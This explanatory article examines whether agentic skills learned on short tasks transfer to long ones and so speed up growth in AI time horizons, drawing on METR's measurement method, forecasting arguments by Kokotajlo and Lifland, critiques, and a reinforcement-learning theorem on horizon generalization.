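# Transfer of agentic skills from short to long tasks, and whether it accelerates growth in AI time horizons

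## What a time horizon is and what the claim says

An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, measured by the time a skilled human would need for the same task. METR, a research non-profit, introduced the measure in 2025 and has applied it to several generations of language models, mostly on software tasks. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on METR's November 2026 update.

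Time horizons have so far grown roughly exponentially, doubling every several months. Some forecasters expect this growth to speed up, partly because they think agents can transfer skills from short tasks to long ones. To finish a long task, an agent has to plan, break the work into parts, check its results, recover from mistakes and use its tools fluently. These general agentic skills look much the same in a ten-minute task as in a ten-day one. If an agent can learn them on short tasks and apply them on long ones, each further doubling of the horizon might take less new learning than the last. In a January note on the limits of time horizons (METR, 2026), a METR researcher points out that the AI Futures model, which forecasts when AI will be able to automate coding, gives very different dates depending on how sharply horizon growth accelerates.

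### Agents and how developers train them

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model reads the task, takes an action such as running a command or editing a file, reads the result and acts again, until it submits an answer or uses up its budget. A program called a scaffold supplies the tools and manages the loop. The model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The whole history of a short task fits in this window, but the history of a long task can outgrow it. The scaffold or the model then has to drop or summarise the older part, which risks losing something that matters later.

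Language models first learn to predict text by training on a very large corpus. Developers then use two main methods to turn them into agents. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of correct behaviour, such as full records of a task done well. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the outcomes, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. The need for a grader limits where reinforcement learning works. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers, and is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to observe.

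### How METR computes a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks that take humans from one second to 30 hours. One of the shortest is a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script (three seconds). Longer tasks include repairing the input files of a molecular simulation (nine minutes), writing a script to convert data from one format to another (56 minutes) and making a trading simulator 30 times faster with custom code for graphics processors (eight hours). Software scores every attempt.

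METR first hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three engineers finish in 40, 60 and 90 minutes and a fourth gives up, the task counts as 60 minutes long, because the failed attempt is excluded and the cube root of 40 × 60 × 90 is 60. When a task has no usable timing, METR uses an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that this applies to 29% of the 228 tasks in the later suite.

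Each agent then attempts each task several times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. Success becomes rarer as human time goes up, and METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 towards 0, against the logarithm of human time. One can write it as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the probability of success, t the human time for the task, h the agent's 50% horizon and β a number for how steeply success falls off. When t equals h, p is one half whatever the value of β. To get the 80% horizon, METR finds the human time at which the same curve passes through 80%.

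An example with invented numbers shows the reading-off. Suppose an agent makes 30 attempts at tasks of each of five lengths:

| Human time for the task | Successes out of 30 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 24 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 20 | 67% |
| 1 hour | 15 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 10 | 33% |
| 4 hours | 6 | 20% |

A curve with h = 1 hour and β = 1 passes through all five points. The agent's 50% horizon is one hour and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes, a quarter as long. Real data are less neat, but the gap is realistic. Kwa and colleagues found 50% horizons four to six times as long as 80% horizons. If the next agent succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 50% of two-hour tasks, the curve has moved one row down the table and the horizon has doubled.

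A time horizon measures a task by how long it takes a human, not by how long the agent runs or how many steps it takes. A task that takes a human 60 minutes counts as 60 minutes long whether an agent finishes it in six minutes and 25 actions or in two hours and 400 actions. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. Many laboratory experiments measure task length in steps, so their results do not convert directly into hours of horizon.

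The parts of a long task, in METR's sense, depend on one another. The typical case is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could divide them up.

A time horizon also depends on whose working time is measured. METR's human testers start each task without prior context, like a new hire or a freelance contractor. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on fixes to METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the agents' success rates matched the contractors' times better. A two-hour horizon is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent can do work that takes two hours for someone who knows the project well. An agent's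 chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Time horizon estimates for individual models are imprecise. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The trend across models is more certain, because an error in the human times tends to shift all models' horizons in the same direction. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis to include uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less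 than 10% in every variant.

### Exponential and superexponential growth

A time horizon grows exponentially when every doubling takes the same amount of time, for example when it rises from one hour to two, then four, then eight, at four-month intervals. It grows superexponentially when each doubling takes less time than the last, or less of some input such as computing power. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, exponential growth is a straight line and superexponential growth bends upwards.

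The difference looks small at first and then becomes enormous. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before. The intervals are 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on, and their total never exceeds 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months, so the horizon would pass any finite length within 40 months. The METR researcher's January note says there is a good argument that growth must eventually take some form like this, since an AI with fully general abilities would have no limit on the length of tasks it could do. That argument doesn't establish when growth would become faster than exponential or whether skill transfer would be the cause.

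Calendar time is also a poor guide to how hard a doubling was. AI companies have been spending increasing amounts on training, so doublings could come faster even if they aren't getting easier. Forecasters account for this with a doubling difficulty factor, d, which is the effort needed for one doubling divided by the effort needed for the previous one. They may measure effort in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If d is 1, every doubling takes the same effort. If d is below 1, each doubling takes less effort than the one before, so growth is superexponential even if effort is added at a steady rate.

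### The claim in three links

The argument from skill transfer to accelerating horizons has three links:

1. Skills that an agent learns on short tasks also work on longer ones.
2. At greater lengths these shared skills, and not knowledge of the subject, decide whether the agent succeeds.
3. Each doubling of the horizon therefore needs less new capability than the last.

Researchers can test transfer directly by training one agent only on short tasks, leaving an identical agent without that training, and comparing the two on long tasks. Skills have transferred if the trained agent does better on tasks much longer than any it practised, but not if its lead disappears as tasks get longer. Benchmark scores are weaker evidence. Nguyen and Fithian report that a fit with one steepness β for all AIs predicts results better on 11 of 12 measures than METR's original fit, which gives each AI its own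 steepness. This means the success curves of newer AIs look much like the older curves shifted towards longer tasks, with gains on short and long tasks arriving together. Transfer would produce that pattern, but so would training on tasks of every length at once, and outsiders rarely know what mix of task lengths a developer used.

Whether shared skills determine success on longer tasks depends on why agents fail them. The claim gains support if agents have all the knowledge a long task requires but fail because they lose track of the plan, miss errors or give up early. Evidence against it would be an agent that plans and checks its work well but fails until someone supplies a missing fact or technique. These causes are hard to distinguish using METR's tasks. Any programmer can recognise a shell script, but writing custom code for graphics processors is a specialism, so the eight-hour task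 requires more expertise as well as more time. Separating the causes requires long tasks whose individual steps are easy.

Other abilities can also hold an agent back. In its January note, METR puts horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times below those for software, partly because the models see screens poorly, and good planning does little to help an agent that misreads the screen. METR also notes that most months-long human tasks require collaboration, while its own tasks are self-contained. Very long tasks may require skills that short tasks never exercise, in which case even perfect transfer of the shared skills would not be enough.

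Testing whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less new capability than the last requires a measure of capability other than the horizon itself. If the horizon is the measure, every doubling is the same gain in capability by definition, so the claim can't be tested. If effective compute is the measure, a run of doublings that each took less than the one before would support the claim, and constant or rising amounts would count against it. Even a clear decline would not show that transfer was responsible, because developers might have found more efficient ways to train on long tasks directly.

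Time horizons may be an uneven measure of AI progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficulty for AIs rises with human time and found almost no rise between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A flat stretch like this can produce a burst of quick doublings. Few humans have done the long tasks under timed conditions, and Faisal reports that the human times in METR's November suite are mostly estimates. If the estimates for long tasks are consistently too high, steady growth will look like acceleration, and if they are too low, they will hide real acceleration.

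Skills can transfer perfectly from short tasks to long ones without making doublings any easier. Suppose an agent performs each step correctly with a probability of 99%, however long the task, and a single wrong step ruins the whole task. It is as reliable at step 500 as at step 5, and it has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps. For the same chance at 138 steps it needs a step accuracy of 99.5%, and at 277 steps 99.75%, so each doubling requires it to halve its error rate. If the first halving takes 100 units of training effort and the second also takes 100, d is 1 and steady effort produces exponential growth. If the second takes 130 because the easy errors were fixed first, d is 1.3 and growth slows down. The claim requires the second halving to take less effort than the first, and transfer alone gives no reason to expect that. Much of the case for easier doublings rests on the possibility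 that the agent can notice and repair its own mistakes, so that a wrong step no longer ruins the task.

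## The argument that long tasks need few new skills

If an agent can do one-hour tasks but not ten-hour tasks, it must lack some skill that only the longer tasks require. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argued in March 2025 that there are fewer of these missing skills as tasks get longer. He was responding to METR's first time horizon results, and he expected each doubling of the time horizon to take about 10% less calendar time than the one before.

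This argument does not rest on measurements. Kokotajlo did not list or count the skills, and he called his reasoning "pretty handwavy". One of the METR paper's authors broadly agreed with him, but said the team had left such reasoning out of the paper as too speculative, because the data could not show whether growth speeds up by 10% or 20% per doubling. In September 2025 METR's David Rein told Filan (2026), in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that METR still did not know whether growth was superexponential. He guessed, with low confidence, that it was a faster exponential. METR likewise wrote in a January 2026 note that there is little data on the question. The AI Futures Project, answering a sceptical reader, agreed that exponential growth is much more common in general but argued that time horizons are a special case.

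The skills argument is also separate from the argument that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an unbounded time horizon, because only the skills argument depends on what agents learn from short tasks. The LessWrong post *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* treats the two arguments as distinct.

### Counting skills by task length

Kokotajlo sorts the skills that humans have and AIs lack by the task length at which each starts to matter. Reading an error message might matter in tasks of a few minutes or more. Keeping track of which parts of a job are finished might start to matter at an hour or two, and noticing that a decision from three weeks ago no longer suits the project matters only in work that lasts for weeks. Kokotajlo expects a great many skills to start mattering at short lengths, a fair number at medium lengths and few at long ones, with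 no new ones beyond roughly a few years. He thinks few skills separate ten-day work from one-day work, compared with the number that separate one-hour work from six-minute work.

He then assumes that AIs learn skills at a constant rate. Some invented counts show what follows. Suppose an agent can already do six-minute tasks and learns ten new skills a month:

| Step in task length | New skills required | Months for the step | Months per doubling |
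|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes to 1 hour | 100 | 10 | 3.0 |
| 1 hour to 10 hours | 60 | 6 | 1.8 |
| 10 to 100 hours | 30 | 3 | 0.9 |
| 100 to 1,000 hours | 12 | 1.2 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 hours | 3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |

Although the agent never learns faster, its time horizon takes three months to double at the start and less than three days at the end. After 20.5 months, it can do tasks that take a human five years of full-time work. It has also learned all 205 skills on the list, so none is left to limit it on longer tasks.

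Because the axis is logarithmic, acceleration requires that going from 100 to 200 hours take less learning than going from one hour to two. That is a much stronger claim than that someone who can manage a 100-hour project can manage one of 101 hours, which most people would accept. If both doublings took 12 new skills, the number of new skills per extra hour would fall a hundredfold, but growth would still be only exponential.

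### What transfer contributes

The table assumes that the agent learns each skill once and can then use it at any length. Without that assumption the agent would have to learn its old skills again at every step, on top of the new ones. The same invented counts give these times in months:

| Step in task length | Full transfer | Agent relearns 10% of earlier skills | Agent relearns all earlier skills |
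|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes to 1 hour | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 hour to 10 hours | 6 | 7 | 16 |
| 10 to 100 hours | 3 | 4.6 | 19 |
| 100 to 1,000 hours | 1.2 | 3.1 | 20.2 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 hours | 0.3 | 2.3 | 20.5 |

With no transfer, each step takes longer than the last and growth slows. With slightly imperfect transfer, growth speeds up at first, but the steps never get much shorter than two months because the agent has to relearn about 20 old skills each time. Growth then settles into a faster exponential. The most dramatic forecasts therefore depend on almost complete transfer.

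Full transfer isn't enough for acceleration either. If the same 205 skills were spread evenly over the five steps, at 41 each, every step would take 4.1 months. The agent would still carry every skill over to every task length, but its horizon would grow exponentially, with no acceleration. Transfer leads to acceleration only if each doubling requires less new learning than the one before. Kokotajlo bases this premise on two assumptions, that longer tasks add fewer new skills and that each skill takes the same effort to learn.

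Transfer could also produce a one-time jump in the time horizon. When a developer starts training models as agents, the training might improve their planning and self-checking on tasks of every length. Once agents had those skills, further growth would depend on something else. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal notes in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) that METR's paper allows for this. According to the paper, agent training in 2024 and 2025 may have captured the easiest gains, in which case growth would slow once those ran out.

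### Long-horizon agency and specialised knowledge

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. One of its supporting documents, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), states that long-horizon reasoning "easily generalizes from short to long time horizons". Extending AI's time horizon from one month to two could therefore take less progress than extending it from one hour to two. Lifland and Jurkovic supported this by observing that, for people, two-month tasks seem only a little harder than one-month tasks, while the gap between one-day and two-day tasks seems larger.

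Lifland and Jurkovic doubted whether the observation carries over to AIs, because AIs had so far relied more on knowledge and less on general reasoning than humans do. A step that is easy for an experienced engineer might therefore not be easy for a model. Lifland gave superexponential growth a probability of 45% and Jurkovic 40%, not counting any speed-up from AIs doing AI research. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

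Eli Lifland set out a fuller version that same month, in a response to titotal. He describes work that takes months or years as a loop. The worker breaks the task into subtasks and attempts them in turn. When an attempt fails, the worker either tries again or changes the overall plan. An agent building an online shop might split the job into product pages, a checkout and a stock database. If the checkout fails its tests, the agent could fix a bug, or discover that the database has no way to reserve an item and redesign the database first. Building the checkout is itself a smaller project, so the agent uses the same loop there.

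Lifland uses the term "long-horizon agency" for the skills needed to run this loop well, which are largely the general agentic skills plus a sense of which directions are promising. He contrasts it with specialised knowledge, his shorthand for whatever helps with very short tasks. An agent mostly needs more knowledge to go from a one-minute to a two-minute horizon, whereas going from 1,000 years to 2,000 would mostly require running the loop better. Between these extremes, the share of progress that depends on long-horizon agency rises as the horizon gets longer.

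He expects progress that depends on agency to take less effective compute per doubling, because the skills involved resemble one another. If a project requires ten unrelated pieces of knowledge, such as the tax rules of ten countries, an agent will probably pick these up at scattered times, and its success on such projects will rise slowly. If the project instead has ten points at which the agent must notice that its plan has failed, an agent that gets better at noticing this will improve at all ten together. Closely related skills should therefore advance more suddenly than unrelated ones.

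Sudden progress can still take a lot of work, because an ability that improves every long task at once may need years of effort to develop. Similarity between the skills explains why the gains would arrive close together, but not how much training must come first. Lifland's case that doublings will get easier also depends partly on the separate argument about unbounded horizons, since he reasons that they must get easier at some point if horizons are ever to become infinite.

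Judging from his own coding projects, Lifland thinks substantial acceleration will begin at task lengths somewhere between weeks and months. A four-month project seems to him to involve much more planning and error correction than a one-month project, and this difference seems larger than the one between four-hour and one-hour projects. He also estimated how hard each doubling would be before checking what his estimates implied for the AI Futures model. Compared with those estimates, the model's curve accelerated too strongly at short horizons relative to long ones. If he is right about the range, the fast doublings of earlier years provide little evidence for or against his argument, because agents have only recently reached tasks of about a working week.

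In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Ajeya Cotra reaches a similar view from the way people organise projects. A person who spends a month on a piece of software can write a design document, divide the work into tickets and assign them to different colleagues. Projects that take several person-years nearly always have milestones and a division of labour. Long projects therefore seem easier to divide than short ones. An agent that can reliably do a day's work might complete a much longer project by splitting it into day-long tasks.

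Dividing a project creates extra work. Somebody has to choose pieces that fit together, brief whoever does them and repair the places where they don't fit. Some steps also can't start until others have finished, so extra workers don't help. An agent can run many copies of itself, but the copies still need a good division of the work. Cotra's observation makes it plausible that planning and coordination decide success on long projects, but it doesn't show that planning a year-long project takes the same skill as planning a one-day project.

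The time people need for a task also doesn't separate agency from expertise. Filan told Rein that solving a simple differential equation may take people who know how about as long as multiplying two two-digit numbers takes people who can multiply, even though the equation requires more education. Rein replied that METR wants to factor out expertise so that time horizons come closer to measuring agency. But some of METR's long tasks still require considerable expertise, so task length is only a rough guide to which of Lifland's two kinds of skill is missing.

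### Skills as matters of degree

Kokotajlo's argument treats a skill as something that an agent either has or lacks. An early objection was that most skills come in degrees. An AI's planning might improve from 50% of human level to 60%, then 70%, and eventually past 100%, without any single moment when it acquires the skill. Kokotajlo agreed that this is usually true, but said it complicates the argument without changing the conclusion.

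That reply understates the objection. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right at any length needs no new skills for longer tasks. But if a single wrong step ruins the task, the agent has to halve its error rate each time task length doubles to keep the same success rate, and the argument doesn't imply that later halvings are easier than earlier ones.

The best reply is that an agent only has to get as good as a person. Humans finish year-long projects without getting nearly every step right, because they catch many of their mistakes later and can repair most of them. Once an agent can do this as well as humans, task length should limit it no more than it limits them. That is a good reason to expect time horizons to rise steeply as AIs approach human level in the relevant skills. It gives less reason to expect each doubling on the way there to be easier than the last, as Kokotajlo's count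 implies.

### The cost of learning the last skills

One objection to Kokotajlo's other assumption, a constant rate of learning, is that skills for long tasks may take longer to learn. titotal points out that there are far more tutorials and worked examples for short tasks than for long ones. An amateur might get through a week-long programming job by following tutorials and copying code, but a year-long job takes someone with years of experience. titotal expects the scarcity of examples to hold language models back even more than people, because the models learn from very large amounts of data. Each long example also contains more text for the model to process, and a long practice attempt costs more to run.

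Transfer partly solves the scarcity of long training examples. If an agent can learn planning and self-checking from short tasks, it doesn't need thousands of year-long examples to learn them. Scarcity then affects only the skills that short tasks never exercise. But those are the new skills that long tasks require, and an agent may have almost nothing to learn them from even if it needs very few.

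In the invented example, the number of new skills falls from 100 to 60, 30, 12 and 3 over the five steps. Every step still takes ten months, and growth is exponential, if the effort per skill rises by a factor of 1.7 at the second step, then 2, 2.5 and 4. If the effort rises faster than that, growth slows down. At the original rate, the last three skills take nine days. If each takes a hundred times as long, because examples are a hundred times scarcer, they take two and a half years. Critics can therefore accept that skills transfer and that long tasks need few new ones, and still reject acceleration.

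titotal also asks for evidence on the size of the effect. A caption elsewhere in AI 2027 suggests that going from one week to one year might be about twice as easy as going from one hour to one week. Each of these moves covers roughly six doublings, and six reductions of 10% do come to about a half, so the caption fits the forecast's assumption. Both figures are judgements by the same team, however, so their agreement shows that the forecast is consistent, not that it is correct.

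The learning rate matters even more under a different model of long tasks. Suppose no skill is specific to tasks of a particular length, and every task is a series of steps drawn at random from 10,000 equally common kinds. An agent that has mastered all but 100 of them fails 1% of steps. To double its horizon, it has to halve that rate by mastering 50 more kinds. The next doubling takes 25 more. The learning required halves with each doubling, so at a constant rate of learning, doubling times would halve as well.

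METR's measurements show nothing so dramatic, although developers were putting much more computing power and data into training over the same years. If the picture is roughly right, the remaining kinds of step must have become harder to learn as their number fell. One likely reason is that common kinds appear thousands of times in training and are learned first, leaving many rare kinds with few examples of each. The number of missing skills may therefore have been falling throughout the period of roughly exponential growth, in which case the fall gives no special reason to expect acceleration now.

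### Abilities that short tasks never use

Long tasks may also require ways of representing a problem that short tasks never do. One critic of Lifland's loop argued that it also describes how a colony of bacteria develops resistance to an antibiotic. Many variants arise, most die, and the survivors produce the next round of variants. Bacteria can't manage a software project, so by this argument the loop must leave out something important. The critic's suggestions included a representation of oneself, the ability to learn while working and a store of memories. Tasks of 12 or 48 hours might each require something of this kind that an agent has had no reason to develop.

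Lifland acknowledges that his two kinds of skill don't cover everything that real work requires. Kokotajlo's picture also allows for new abilities, since each could be one more skill in the tail. But the number of missing skills gives little idea of how much a single one can limit an agent. If an agent lacks one skill that matters for tasks of ten hours or more, its horizon will stay near ten hours until it learns that skill, however many others it learns. Having fewer skills left to learn makes a long delay less likely, but one that is hard to learn could still hold up every later doubling.

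METR measures a task's length by timing only the people who succeed at it, and few people succeed at the most ambitious tasks. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem after about seven years, but many excellent mathematicians had tried and failed before him. METR's method would count the proof as a seven-year task, although few people could do it in seven years or at all. If many multi-year tasks are like this, they require abilities that most experts lack, and the longest tasks may require more new skills than Kokotajlo supposes. Ordinary engineering projects of a year or two are less affected, since competent people routinely finish them.

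### Memory and abstraction

How much an agent can keep in mind may limit it on long tasks more than its skills do. An agent that stays coherent for one hour can reach two hours either by holding twice as much information or by compressing what it knows into more abstract terms, as a programmer does when thinking of "the payment system" instead of its 4,000 lines of code.

In the standard design, a language model compares each piece of text in its context window with the others, so holding ten times as much text can take a hundred times as many comparisons. Defenders of the skills argument answer that people don't need ten times the memory for a ten-year project that they need for a one-year project. The human example shows that a solution is possible, and developers may well find one, perhaps by changing the design of the models. But that solution may still require a lot of resources, and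 if every doubling of the time horizon requires another such extension of memory, doublings won't be easy even if models lack few skills.

Compression also has limits. Some students get stuck at algebra and others at recursion, in which a procedure calls itself, and for many people each further level of abstraction takes much more study than the one before. They might master these ideas with enough time, so this doesn't prove that minds have a fixed ceiling. But a steep increase in the study needed for each level would damage the argument about doublings nearly as much as a ceiling would. If each doubling of task length required one more level of abstraction, doublings would get harder.

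But agents don't have to keep everything in mind. Like people, they can write design documents, keep lists of unfinished work and look things up. In large software projects, a familiar failure is for an agent to duplicate an existing function because the original is no longer in its context window. More memory would prevent this, but so would searching the code before writing anything new, which an agent can practise on a ten-minute task.

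## A theorem on when short-task competence extends to long tasks

In *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) show exactly when practice on short tasks is enough for long ones, for a simple kind of agent that moves through an environment towards a goal. They prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that can reach every nearby goal can also reach every distant one without further training. They call this property horizon generalization.

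The conditions are strict, and none of the neural networks in the paper's experiments fully met them. But the paper also gives a measure of how far an agent falls short, which one can use to work out how much transfer would add to a time horizon.

### Goals, distances and waypoints

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action. A goal-conditioned policy takes two inputs, the current state and the goal state. In a maze, a state is a position, and one policy can steer the agent to any square given as the goal. The agent earns a reward only when it reaches the goal. The layout and the rules of movement are the same whether the goal is 5 steps away or 500, so only distance makes one trip harder than another.

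Myers and colleagues measure distance with a quasimetric. This is a function that gives zero from a state to itself, a positive number between any two different states, and obeys the triangle inequality:

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

Here s is the starting state, g is the goal, and w is any other state. The inequality means that going from s to g through w can't be shorter than the direct distance. Unlike an ordinary distance, a quasimetric can differ between the two directions, which suits tasks where some actions are hard to undo. For example, deleting a file takes one action, but rewriting it may take hundreds.

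A waypoint is a state on a shortest route to the goal. A policy is planning-invariant if it takes the same action when aimed at the goal as when aimed at the waypoint. Such a policy gains nothing from a planner that divides the route into stages, because it already takes the same actions without one.

A policy that always picks the action that leaves the smallest quasimetric distance to the goal can have this property. In the example, the best first action towards the waypoint starts a 4-step route. The remaining 6 steps extend it to a 10-step route to the goal. No route to the goal is shorter, so the same action is also a best first action towards the goal. If several routes tie, the policy must break the tie the same way whether it is heading for the waypoint or the goal.

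### How mastery spreads from near goals to far ones

The proof works by repeated doubling. Suppose a planning-invariant policy takes a best action towards every goal up to 10 steps away, from every starting state. If a goal is 20 steps away, some waypoint lies 10 steps along a shortest route, and the policy takes a best action towards that waypoint. Because the policy is planning-invariant, it takes the same action when aimed at the goal itself. The goal is then 19 steps away, and the same reasoning applies. After ten steps, the goal is within the original 10-step range.

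The policy therefore masters every goal up to 20 steps away. Repeating the argument from 20 steps gives 40, then 80, and ten doublings in all give 10,240. The agent learns nothing new during these doublings. In this ideal case, the horizon jumps straight from the trained distance to the full extent of the environment, rather than growing through a series of progressively easier doublings.

The proof assumes that the policy succeeds at every nearby goal from every state. A single exception can make many long trips fail. For example, an agent that can cross any room but can't open one particular door can't reach any goal behind it, however well it plans. The proof also assumes that long trips pass only through states that the short trips already covered, so a distant goal involves a new combination of start and goal but no new states. Myers and colleagues leave generalization to unseen states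 outside the paper's scope.

Planning invariance also matters, because without it a policy can act correctly for every goal within H steps and still take a wrong action for a goal H + 1 steps away. Myers and colleagues prove this by constructing such a policy. Kokotajlo counts missing skills on the assumption that once an agent has a skill, it works at any length. The theorem gives a condition under which this would be true, but the counterexample shows that it isn't true of skills in general.

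The result is familiar for small environments, where Q-learning, one of the oldest reinforcement learning methods, can store a value for every state and action in a table and build long routes out of short ones. It is harder to achieve when the environment is too large for a table and a neural network has to estimate distances between states that never appeared together in training. A network that satisfies the triangle inequality can't rate a long trip as longer than the sum of its parts, but its estimates can still be wrong. If it estimates a short distance where no short route exists, that error can shorten its estimates for many other trips.

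### Retention and reach

Real agents lose some reliability with each doubling of distance. Myers and colleagues describe this loss with a retention factor, η, the fraction of its success rate that an agent keeps when the goal is twice as far away. If η is 0.8 and the agent reaches every goal at 10 steps, it reaches 80% of goals at 20 steps, 64% at 40 and 51% at 80.

They then define the policy's reach, which adds up its success rates over all distances, with the trained distance as the unit. In the worst case that η allows, the sum is

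reach = 1 + η(2 − 1) + η²(4 − 2) + η³(8 − 4) + …

The initial 1 covers goals within the trained distance, where success is certain. Goals between one and two times that distance contribute η × 1, goals between two and four times contribute η² × 2, and so on. After the second term, each band is twice as wide as the previous one and has η times its success rate, so each term is 2η times the one before.

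If η is below 0.5, the terms shrink and the reach is 1 + η/(1 − 2η). That comes to 1.125 when η is 0.1 and 3 when η is 0.4. At 0.5 or above, the terms stop shrinking and the sum is infinite.

An infinite reach is much weaker than an infinite time horizon. At η = 0.5, the success rate halves each time the distance to the goal doubles, so an agent fails on 99.9% of goals about 1,000 times as far away as those it trained on. The sum is infinite only because the bands of distant goals keep getting wider. Someone who wants an agent to finish a particular long job cares about its success rate at that length, and for any η below 1, that rate falls towards zero as jobs get longer.

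### From retention to a time horizon

The same model implies a 50% horizon, although the paper doesn't calculate one. If success at the trained length is 1, it is η^k after k doublings. It therefore falls to one half when

k = ln 0.5 / ln η

and the 50% horizon is 2^k times the trained length. The figures below illustrate the model and are not measurements of any agent.

| η | Doublings until success is 50% | 50% horizon ÷ trained length | 80% horizon ÷ trained length |
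|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.25 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.7 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 8.6 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 96 | 4.3 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 11,700 | 20 |

Suppose an agent has an η of 0.8 and has mastered tasks of up to one hour, which gives it a 50% horizon of 8.6 hours. To double that to about 17 hours at the same η, its developers have to train it to mastery on two-hour tasks, and the next doubling requires four-hour tasks. Transfer makes the horizon 8.6 times the trained length at every stage, but each doubling of the horizon still requires doubling the trained length. On a logarithmic chart, transfer raises the line without changing its slope. Whether the doublings get easier depends on how the cost of training grows with task length, which η does not affect.

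If η itself improves, each equal gain multiplies the horizon by a larger factor than the last. Raising η from 0.5 to 0.6 makes the horizon 1.3 times as long, and the next three gains of 0.1 multiply it by 1.5, then 2.2, then 11. Steady gains in η would therefore produce superexponential growth even if developers never lengthened the training tasks. This is perhaps the clearest way that improving transfer, rather than a fixed level of transfer, could make successive doublings easier.

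But η may become harder to raise. If a first year of work raises η from 0.50 to 0.71, and the following years raise it to 0.79, 0.84 and 0.87, the horizon doubles once a year, which is ordinary exponential growth. Smaller gains would slow that growth. Myers and colleagues compare learning methods with one another and do not estimate how η rises with effort, so we can't tell from their results which pattern is more likely.

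In METR's data, the 50% horizon is four to six times the 80% horizon, so success falls from 80% to 50% over 2 to 2.6 doublings of task length. This suggests an average retention of roughly 0.8 per doubling, although benchmark data can't show how much of it comes from transfer. On the fitted curve, retention also falls as tasks get longer. In the invented example that introduced the curve, the agent keeps 83% of its success rate from 15 to 30 minutes but only 60% from two hours to four.

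A constant η is a generous assumption. If an agent has a fixed chance of a fatal mistake at every step, its success rate is squared each time the task length doubles. A 90% success rate becomes 81%, then 66%, then 43%, so retention drops at each doubling. For η to stay constant, the average risk per step has to fall as the task goes on.

### Experiments in mazes and with simulated robots

Myers and colleagues first tested the theory in a small maze, using 3,000 random walks of 50 steps each as training data. Only 14% of the possible pairs of start and goal appeared in that order on the same walk, so most pairs in the test were new. One policy estimated distances directly from the walks and moved to whichever square seemed closest to the goal. Another first corrected these estimates by replacing a distance whenever a route through a third square gave a shorter total, repeating this until nothing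 changed.

The corrected distances obey the triangle inequality, and the policy that used them showed almost perfect horizon generalization. Adding a planner that supplied halfway points did not improve the policy. This confirms that the theorem works as expected in a simple case, although the correction is close to Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths.

They then replaced the table of distances with small neural networks. CMD-1, whose network has the triangle inequality built into its structure, did best, with an η of about 0.8. L2 architectures, which turn the state and the goal into points and measure the straight-line distance between them, had an η of about 0.5. A general-purpose network without any such geometry did worse. In the illustrative model, raising η from 0.5 to 0.8 extends the horizon from twice the trained length to 8.6 times.

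Methods that gained less from a planner also tended to have a higher η, as the theorem suggests. However, the comparison covers only five trained variants in one maze, and a policy that moved at random did not fit the pattern. The random policy is perfectly planning-invariant because it moves the same way whether it is given the goal or a waypoint. But it often missed even nearby goals, so it had no short-range skill to extend. Myers and colleagues therefore describe planning invariance as necessary but not sufficient for horizon generalization.

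The next test used the "ant", a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints to control. Training covered only goals within 10 metres, and testing went up to 30 metres. No method generalized perfectly, but some kept part of their success beyond the trained distance. Both the learning algorithm and the network architecture affected how much they kept.

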